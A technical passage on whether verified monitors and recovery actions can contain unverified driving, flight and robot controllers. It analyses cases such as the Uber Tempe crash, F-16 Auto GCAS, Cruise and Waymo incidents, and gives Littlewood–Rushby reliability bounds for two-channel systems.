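The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions about other drivers. If the car in front is assumed to brake at up to 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the example rises from 39 to 50 metres. If its braking were assumed to be unlimited, the rule would treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle and require 95 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because higher ones are safer but obstruct traffic. The guarantee also requires assumptions about what the car cannot see, for instance that no hidden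 car is approaching a junction above a certain speed.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that changing road conditions make it hard to keep the guarantee without making the car too cautious. In its example, the safe distance rises to 119 metres if the car behind is on a wet patch and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, while the car in front keeps its grip. Keeping 119 metres everywhere will annoy other drivers and invite them to cut in, but a car that keeps 39 metres must recognise the wet patch in time.

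The formula also assumes correct measurements. If the car in front is travelling at 28 metres per second but the sensors report 30, the calculated distance is 7.25 metres too short. If both cars then brake as the formula assumes, the car behind hits the one in front at √(2 × 6 × 7.25), or about 9.3 metres per second. A speed error of 2 metres per second is therefore worse here than a distance error of 2 metres.

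Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately, proposing that at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They expect about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to be enough to validate the subsystems for a target of one fatality per billion hours. So few hours are enough only if the subsystems seldom miss the same object, and Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates applies here too. As Jackson and colleagues point out, RSS uses the car's full perception system, so it can be tolerant and sensitive but is unlikely to be verifiable. The two methods can work together, since a certificate could provide evidence that an RSS rule is satisfied.

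### A learned driver beside a conventional one

Some production cars run two driving systems in parallel. In NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned system does the core driving, turning sensor data into actions. NVIDIA says a conventional system adds redundancy and guardrails. The conventional system is part of Halos, the company's name for its safety hardware, software and development processes.

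Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models for driving, meant to reason through rare situations step by step. The first model has 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as deployed on the learned side of DRIVE AV. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that the large models are meant to act as "teachers", which developers adapt and compress before putting them in cars. Both accounts can be true if the car runs a smaller model derived from the published one. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. It presumably helps decide which system to follow.

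The public evidence consists mainly of ratings and assessments, which Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, sets out for the company:

- The CLA earned the highest overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety programme, tested in 2025. The score covers protection in a crash as well as emergency braking, lane-keeping and speed assistance.
- TÜV SÜD, a testing company, certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process.
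- NVIDIA's in-car operating system conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electronics and software.
- TÜV Rheinland, another testing company, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, and NVIDIA passed.

These are meaningful achievements, but none measures how often the conventional system catches a dangerous mistake by the learned one. ISO 26262 also deals mainly with faults. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car whose electronics and software work exactly as designed can still crash because the design leads to a bad decision.

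To support a claim of containment, NVIDIA would need to show how often both systems miss the same obstacle and what the car does when they disagree. The conventional system also faces the dilemma Jackson and colleagues describe. If its perception is simple, it will miss things or brake needlessly, and if its perception is as capable as the learned system's, it will be hard to verify. A second system built differently may still catch many errors, but that benefit has to be measured.

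### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

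| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
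| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The sensors had located her, but the software did not correctly predict her path. A distance rule that relied on these predictions would have failed as well.

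The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. They expected the human operator to take over in an emergency, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, Uber had chosen tolerance over sensitivity and relied on the operator to respond when the software did not.

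The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. But the software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching that maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time remaining.

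The Volvo's own emergency braking worked independently of Uber's software, but it switched off whenever that software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the benefit, but they are still strong evidence that switching off the simpler system removed valuable protection.

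The operator could also have prevented the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber then removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and worked with Volvo so that both braking systems could run together. In Uber's simulation of the same encounter, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so this result gave little indication of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45.

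## Whether a safe recovery action exists

The fifth premise of the argument for containment is that an acceptable recovery action is always available. Some machines can satisfy this premise by stopping, but for others, stopping causes an accident. The Uber car in Tempe had a safe recovery action because it could have braked earlier, but its design failed to use it.

A safe state is one in which a machine can remain without hurting anyone, even if its main controller never works again. A recovery action is a series of commands that takes the machine from its present state to a safe one. Whenever the monitor switches, the following must hold:

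- The machine can still carry out the action with the power, grip and sensors it has left.
- The action does no harm on the way.
- The state it leads to is safe in that place, and stays safe until help arrives or normal operation resumes.

ASTM's coverage rule makes designers look for such an action at every operating point, but it cannot guarantee that they will find one.

### An arm that can stop

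A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is the easiest case. Its usual recovery action is a protective stop, which a safety device triggers automatically, such as when someone walks too close. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has covered such stops for years. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* also lists minimum separation distances and monitored standstill, in which a safety system checks that a stopped arm stays still, among the subjects of the 2025 edition.

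Speed and separation monitoring lets people and a moving arm share a space without a fence. The arm must stop before anyone can reach it. The rule first appeared in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now part of ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. In simplified notation, the minimum distance is

S = u(R + T) + wR + D + C + Z.

Here u is the speed at which the person approaches and w is the speed of the arm towards them. R is the time the system takes to react, T is the time the arm then takes to stop, and D is the distance it travels while stopping. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it uses 1.6 metres per second for u.

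Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes another 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. If C is 20 centimetres and Z is 6 centimetres, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 1.15 metres. The 0.64 metres, more than half the total, allows for the person walking towards the arm.

The fifth premise holds here because the arm can stop from any position, and a stationary arm is usually harmless. The main exception is an arm that has already trapped someone. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that pushes a body part aside from contact that clamps it. If the arm stops while pressing a hand against a table, the hand stays trapped until the arm backs away or someone pushes it away, so the arm must be able to do the first or allow the second. The separation rule avoids this by stopping the arm before contact.

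### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

A fighter aircraft can usually climb to avoid danger, although it cannot stop in mid-air. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times normal gravity), then returns control to the pilot.

It is meant to keep disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had given the F-16 six different warning systems without changing its accident rate per flight hour. Pilots ignored warnings that came too early, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to any warning.

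Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, describe the calculation, which the system repeats continually:

1. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
2. Scan a digital terrain map in a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into any turn. Divide the area into strips across the flight path and keep the highest point in each, producing a side view of the ground.
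3. Lay the predicted path over this side view. If they touch anywhere, start the recovery.

The comparison needs a safety buffer, or the recovery would begin only when it was already too late.

The height needed to recover depends heavily on how steep the dive is. Suppose an F-16 is travelling at 200 metres per second and takes one second to roll level. In a 30-degree dive, it loses 100 metres during the roll. Gravity offsets about 1 g of the pull-up, leaving roughly 4 g to curve the flight path, so the aircraft follows an arc with a radius of about 1,020 metres. It loses another 137 metres before levelling out, or 237 in total. In a 60-degree dive, the total is 683 metres. A system that always intervened at 500 metres would act far too early in the 30-degree dive and too late in the 60-degree one.

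### Why preventing collisions comes third

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system becomes inactive.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to open-source versions of the technology, explains the reasoning behind this order. If the system can't determine which way up the aircraft is, an automatic pull-up could fly it into the ground. If the system keeps interrupting normal flying, pilots will switch it off and lose its protection.

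When it is unclear whether intervention is needed, Simplex switches to the recovery controller, while Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control. The Auto GCAS rule is sensible when the pilot is usually right and a mistaken pull-up could be fatal. It would be a poor rule for an unverified neural network, because a single sensor failure could both cause errors in the network's output and disable the protection against them.

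To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which helped identify recoveries they had begun earlier or later than intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). The nuisance budget is the time between the pilots' comfort limit and the last moment at which a maximum-performance recovery would clear the ground. An automatic recovery that starts within this time is timely. Pilots also expect the recovery to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, as they would themselves.

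Burns put the pilots' limit at about 1.5 seconds, and said that the team designed the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, state the criterion mathematically. At least one control must be at its limit until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground, and

smallest height above the terrain = required buffer.

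A recovery that clears the buffer by 100 metres started too early.

This criterion leaves little room for error. In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft descends 25 metres in a quarter of a second, so an unexpected error of that size in the map or the predicted path could use up the whole reserve. Altunkaya and Ozkol's version, based on control barrier functions, recovered a simulated F-16 from 499 of 500 random dives. A valid barrier proof covers every dive that meets its conditions, so the remaining dive presumably violated one of them.

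### What the F-16 record shows

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The count appears not to have risen recently. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

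Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights. By the 3/n rule, this supports an upper limit of about one failure in 560 recoveries, provided that real emergencies resemble the tests. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal crashes of this type, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as the share of past incidents that the system was designed to prevent.

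Counting a save also requires judging what would otherwise have happened. The F-22 uses a simpler version of the system, based on a preset altitude. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves for it and Lockheed Martin counts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (The Aviationist, 2022) describes a disputed case in which the pilot recovered after the system sounded a warning but before it took control. The warning, rather than the automatic recovery, may well have saved the aircraft.

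This record matters for certification mainly because the controller being contained is a human pilot. Nobody has proved a pilot correct, and some of the rescued pilots were unconscious. The saves are therefore good evidence that a simple recovery can protect a system even when its main controller has failed completely.

The F-16 saves are weaker evidence about learned controllers. If each aircraft flies 300 hours a year, as Griffin and colleagues assumed, 600 F-16s flying for 12 years would need saving about once every 180,000 flight hours. A learned controller might need help far more often, and in situations that a trained pilot would avoid.

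Pilots also contribute to the recovery. Burns described a pilot who regained control during the pull-up and pulled 7 g, levelling out about 1,300 feet higher than the system alone would have. A pilot can also override a mistaken recovery, whereas a drone has nobody on board to do so. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more recklessly, much as some neural networks came to depend on their safety filters.

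### When climbing is not enough

A light aircraft has weaker recovery actions than a fighter. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes tests, done for the FAA, of a version for small civilian aircraft. This version used software from NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture and a commercial autopilot. Certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so the aircraft must start its recovery earlier than a fighter would. FAA VAIL Project explains that slower aircraft can often turn away from terrain they can't climb over, so they need at least three possible escapes: a straight climb and a climbing turn in each direction.

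Suppose a light aircraft is flying at 60 metres per second and can climb at 4 metres per second. A ridge 2 kilometres ahead rises 300 metres above it. The aircraft will have climbed only 133 metres when it reaches the ridge. In open country it can turn away, because a turn at a 45-degree bank has a radius of about 370 metres. But turning back requires about 740 metres of width, so in a valley 600 metres wide the aircraft can neither clear the ridge nor turn back.

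The last chance to recover was before the aircraft entered the valley. A monitor that looks far enough ahead could turn the aircraft away in time, but a pilot who knows a way through would consider that a nuisance. In this case, the fifth premise holds only if the monitor restricts normal flying much more.

The test aircraft made 53 flights totalling about 61 hours. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and seldom intervened needlessly, although the tests also uncovered critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues call an activation a nuisance if it is unnecessary but does not require the pilot to act, and unsafe if it could lead to an accident unless the pilot intervenes.

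Recovery from one hazard can also create another. Burns noted that Auto GCAS's pull-up could cause a mid-air collision. Her team developed a second system that exchanges data with nearby aircraft to choose among nine manoeuvres, then combined it with Auto GCAS. Wetsig reports in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that the combined algorithms performed well in flight tests in 2017, but that the F-16 could not yet use them because it still lacked a suitable data link.

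### Robots that fall when they stop

A humanoid robot can stand still only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If an emergency stop cuts their power, the robot falls. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a uniform rod, its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second. It could fall on anyone standing within 1.7 metres.

Even an ordinary stop requires skill. In a simple model, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height h comes to rest if it places its foot a distance

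v√(h/g)

ahead of that centre, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Roboticists call this place the capture point. At 1 metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, it is 30 centimetres ahead. If a box or somebody's foot is there, the robot has to find a different sequence of steps.

A humanoid robot could recover by kneeling, sitting down or falling away from people. Any of these may need working motors, joint sensors and balance software, so the recovery controller may be nearly as complex as the walking controller. Humanoids therefore weaken the third premise, that engineers can prove a small container safe, as well as the fifth. Cutting power becomes acceptable again if everyone stays outside the area where the robot could fall, but then people cannot work beside the robot.

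According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing rules for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around, and those for driverless industrial trucks exclude robots that balance actively. The engineering association IEEE (2025) treats stability as one of three critical themes for future humanoid standards.

ISO lists the new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft. The draft proposes safety requirements for self-balancing robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms on industrial sites where the ground may be uneven. It would not apply to a humanoid in a home. Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. Novanta describes the challenge as designing safety systems for machines that can lose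 stability. The experts are still negotiating the standard's wording.

### A recovery that dragged a pedestrian

A car can usually stop safely, but its designers must also decide what it should do next. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour and seriously injuring her.

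Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misidentified the collision as a side impact, and the car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs, which the software briefly detected but did not classify or track.

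The car could have recovered safely by staying where it was. The case therefore contradicts the fourth premise, that the container can detect danger in time, more directly than the fifth. The software detected the collision but not the person under the car, so its response was harmful. A proof that the car could steer to the kerb without hitting anything would not have helped if the proof assumed that the space under the car was empty.

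Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. But stopping after every collision would cause other problems. A car that stops in a traffic lane after a scratch may cause another crash, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about driverless cars blocking its crews.

### Stopping all over a city

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car stopped and sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

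Waymo reported three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the power cut caused a surge of requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting long enough to worsen congestion. The company suspended its service and directed cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in stages.

The fifth premise fails in this case because the recovery became unacceptable when many cars used it at once. One car waiting briefly at a junction does little harm, but many can block a street and delay an ambulance. The cars also needed the same remote staff to get moving again. A team that can answer 80 requests a minute can keep up with 70, but at 100 the queue grows by 20 every minute. Testing each car alone, or assuming the cars stop independently, would miss this problem.

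Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce unnecessary stops, but it also makes safety depend more on the main controller, and the stop was meant to reduce that dependence.

### Certifying the stop before moving

A robot can avoid some of these situations by refusing to move until it has a plan for stopping. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, describe a planner called GeoDiff that does this for wheeled robots in tight spaces. Before the robot moves, a checker must confirm the following for every starting position and disturbance that the model allows:

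- The robot's whole body avoids obstacles throughout the journey.
- At every moment when the rules permit an emergency stop, the robot can brake without hitting anything.
- If it completes the journey, it comes to rest inside the goal, facing the right way.

An emergency stop along the way is safe but doesn't count as reaching the goal.

The planner also repairs near misses. Suppose the robot has to stop within 5 centimetres of a mark, but is calculated to stop between 2 and 8 centimetres past it. Moving the final part of the journey back by 3 to 7 centimetres brings all the possible stopping points within the limit. If they were spread over 12 centimetres, no shift would work, because the permitted range is only 10 centimetres wide. The checker examines every repaired plan from the beginning, because the new path may pass closer to a wall.

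Zheng and colleagues tested the planner on 139 tasks derived from building floor plans. Each task required a rectangular robot 90 centimetres long to go through a doorway, turn and stop. The table shows how many tasks each method certified within 15 seconds.

| Method | Stop within 5 cm | Stop within 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDiff | 61 | 102 |
| Same stopping check, without repairs or reuse of calculations | 44 | 97 |
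| Earlier version of the planner | 27 | 83 |
| Best conventional planner, with its routes converted for the checker | 13 | 26 |

In the 5-centimetre test, the best conventional planner found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 led to a certificate. Finding a route is evidently much easier than finding a certified stop, although some of the failures came from converting the routes. On a set of public maps, GeoDiff certified 202 of 270 tasks for a small wheeled robot and 109 for a body shaped like a wheelchair.

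Requiring a certificate would also have made the robot refuse 78 of the 139 tasks under the 5-centimetre limit. Some of those tasks may have had no safe solution, but in others the planner may have run out of time. Refusing to start is harmless for a parked robot, but an aircraft already in flight needs a route even if the planner can't certify one.

The guarantee rests on six assumptions:

1. The model covers the robot's real shape, movements and starting positions.
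2. Steering errors, delays and braking stay within stated limits.
3. The map includes all the space that obstacles could occupy until the plan finishes.
4. When the calculation lets two position errors cancel out, they really do have the same cause.
5. The checker's calculations are sound. Zheng and colleagues proved the main theorem by hand but did not verify the checker's code with a proof assistant.
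6. Each movement and stop finishes in time.

The second assumption did not hold in simulated driving tests. A separate controller followed the routes from certified plans but not all of their detailed instructions, so the guarantee did not cover it. It collided twice in 710 runs, both times on the same task with disturbances added. A conventional system had 36 collisions in the same number of runs, so the certified routes still seem useful.

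The third assumption also limits how long the certificate holds, because Zheng and colleagues do not assume that a stopped robot stays safe indefinitely in a changing world. For example, their method could certify that a delivery robot can stop safely in front of a fire exit, but the robot would have to move again once people needed to use the exit.

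## How much reliability containment adds

Suppose the warehouse cart's network fails to brake for a crate once in every 10,000 approaches. Engineers have verified a monitor and a recovery controller, together called the container, that should stop the cart when the network fails. Even if stopping is always safe, an assessor still has to decide what failure rate the developer may claim for the whole system.

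Multiplying the main controller's failure rate by the share of failures the container misses gives a valid estimate only if that share describes that particular controller's failures in real use. For example, if the controller creates a danger in one approach in 10,000 and the container misses one danger in 1,000, the estimate is one failure in 10 million approaches. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) makes a similar calculation to meet a target of less than 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per flight hour. It multiplies the flight computer's failure rate by the share of failures that the monitor misses, then adds the monitor's own hardware failures. A share measured in other situations may be far too optimistic, because the situations that defeat the main controller tend to be hard for the monitor too.

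### Hard situations can defeat both

Suppose one approach in 100 is hard because low sun shines through the loading door. The network and a camera-based container each fail in a tenth of the hard approaches and never in the others, so each fails in one approach in 1,000. Both fail together in 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of approaches, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates, even though neither failure causes the other.

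Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller expressed this effect in a general model in 1989. For each situation x, let a(x) be the chance that the main controller fails and m(x) the chance that the container fails, taken over all the programs their developers might have produced. Then

P(both fail) = P(main controller fails) × P(container fails) + Cov(a, m).

The covariance, Cov(a, m), is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both parts. In the example it is 0.000099, which is nearly all of the joint failure probability. The covariance can be negative if each part is strong where the other is weak, but Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system (*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, 2013). Estimating the covariance directly seems as hard as measuring the whole system's failure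 rate.

Experiments confirm that separately written programs share failures. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program without communicating, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

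Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, a factor of about three. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left fewer than one failure per million.

Retraining the main controller can also change what share of dangers the monitor catches. Suppose a car's controller creates 100 dangers per million kilometres and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10 crashes. After retraining, the controller creates only 20 dangers, but 15 are of a kind the monitor can't detect. The controller is five times safer on its own, yet the car crashes 15 times instead of 10. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect by replaying simulated crashes with a monitor switched on. It found that further training could make the monitor less effective, and could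 even make the car less safe while making its controller safer. The simulated car was primitive, so the study shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

### A container that may be perfect

Littlewood came across a different kind of two-part system in the early 1990s, while helping to assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. A second system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either could shut down the reactor. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how reliable such a pair can be claimed to be.

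A "perfect" component, as the term is used here, is one that will never fail, however long it operates. Failure means violating the actual safety requirement, which may differ from the written specification, so a flawless proof that a component meets the wrong specification doesn't make it perfect. Nobody can be certain that a container is perfect, but an assessor can judge how likely it is to be imperfect.

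Let p be the main controller's probability of failure on demand and q the container's probability of imperfection. On any demand, there are three cases:

- If the main controller succeeds, the system is safe.
- If the main controller fails and the container is perfect, the system is still safe.
- If the main controller fails and the container is imperfect, the system may fail. The calculation assumes that it always does.

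Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(main controller fails and container is imperfect) = p × q.

The final step multiplies two probabilities, which would be wrong if both were ordinary failure rates. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain the difference with two urns in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*. One urn holds every demand the system could receive, and the other holds every program the container's developers could have produced. Whether the main controller fails depends on the demand drawn, and whether the container is imperfect depends on the program drawn. Neither draw affects the other, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Two ordinary failures both depend on the same demand, so a hard demand makes both more likely.

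Low sun may trigger a fault in the container only if the fault is already there. The calculation already accounts for this by assuming that an imperfect container fails whenever the main controller does.

With p at one in 10,000 and q at one in 1,000, the system's probability of failure is at most one in 10 million per demand. This is an average over two possibilities. If the container is perfect, a fleet of carts that uses it will have no such failures. If it is imperfect, every cart has the same fault, and the fleet could fail in one approach in 10,000. Over a million approaches, the assessor would therefore give a 99.9% chance of no failures and, in the worst case, a 0.1% chance of about a hundred.

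The result also holds after the main controller is retrained, because q doesn't depend on that controller. Engineers only have to estimate p again. But the result doesn't help with the camera-based container in the earlier example, which is known to fail in low sun, so q is 1 and the bound is p. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds that the system needs a guaranteed safe state and a perfect way to tell when the main controller has failed dangerously.

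### From demands to hours

One in 10 million is a probability per demand, so an engineer multiplies it by the number of demands per hour to compare it with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition.

| System | Demands | Upper limit on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | 2 per year | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Aircraft protection | 1 per 100 flight hours | 10⁻⁹ |
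| Warehouse cart | 10 per hour | 10⁻⁶ |

By this standard, therefore, the same container is more than adequate for the reactor and just adequate for the aircraft, but it falls short by a factor of a thousand for the cart.

A controller that flies an aircraft works continuously, so it has no separate demands. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby replace p with f, the rate at which the main controller violates a safety requirement. The rate of undetected violations is then at most f × q. If f is 10⁻⁴ per hour and q is one in 1,000, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times aviation's target. Meeting the target with the same monitor would require an f of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which, by the 3/n rule, takes about three million failure-free hours to demonstrate.

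Littlewood and Rushby add a separate rate, M₁, for failures of anything the two parts share. One example is a distance sensor that misleads both the network and the monitor. Improving the monitor's proof does not reduce this rate.

### Activations when nothing is wrong

A monitor also creates a new danger, because it may intervene when the main controller is working properly. Littlewood and Rushby include this in a formula for the expected harm per hour, which is at most

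c₁(M₁ + f × q₁) + c₂(M₂ + g × q₂).

The first part covers missed dangers and the second covers needless activations. In each part, c is the harm from one event, M is the rate due to shared components, and q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in that respect. The quantity g is the rate of needless activations if the monitor is imperfect.

Suppose a drone's main controller would cause a crash once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing such a failure. The recovery is an emergency landing, and one landing in 100 ends in a crash. The monitor also sometimes orders a landing when nothing is wrong, so q₂ is 1. The table shows the expected crashes per million flight hours, ignoring shared components.

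| Needless landings | Missed dangers | Justified landings | Needless landings that crash | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One per 50 hours | 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 201.1 |
| One per 1,000 hours | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 11.1 |
| One per 100,000 hours | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The oversensitive monitor in the second row catches almost every danger but doubles the number of crashes. It makes the drone safer only if it triggers fewer than about one needless landing per 100 hours. Littlewood and Rushby's formula leaves out the harm a recovery can do when it is needed, so the table adds a column for justified landings. In the last row, those landings cause most of the crashes, so improving the recovery would help more than improving the monitor.

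Designers can respond by making a monitor less sensitive, as with Auto GCAS's nuisance criterion, but the monitor may then miss a real problem. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer managing the fuel could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and should seldom cause a false alarm.

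The opposite failure occurred on an American Airlines A300 in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

That monitor did what its designers had specified. A low probability of imperfection is therefore of little use if the monitor checks a poor indicator of danger. Littlewood and Rushby point out that an indicator may work well in one situation and badly in another, so engineers have to measure how often it is wrong.

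### When doubts about both parts go together

The derivation treats p and q as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and evidence about one can change beliefs about the other. If the network fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the company misunderstood the requirements. The container could then be wrong for the same reason.

Littlewood and Rushby propose putting all such shared doubts into a single number, C, and assuming that a shared fault would make the system fail on every demand. The limit becomes approximately

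C + p × q.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which matches a recommended limit on claims about common-cause faults in British nuclear safety assessments. This raises the cart's limit from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵ per demand, so containment improves on the network's 10⁻⁴ by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Even a container certain to be perfect would do no better.

They argue that C is unnecessary for a monitor that checks a safety property directly, because such a monitor has so little in common with the main controller. That is plausible for many coding errors but less so for assumptions about the world. If nobody at the company expected crates to move, both the network's training data and the braking rule may be wrong about a crate that slides.

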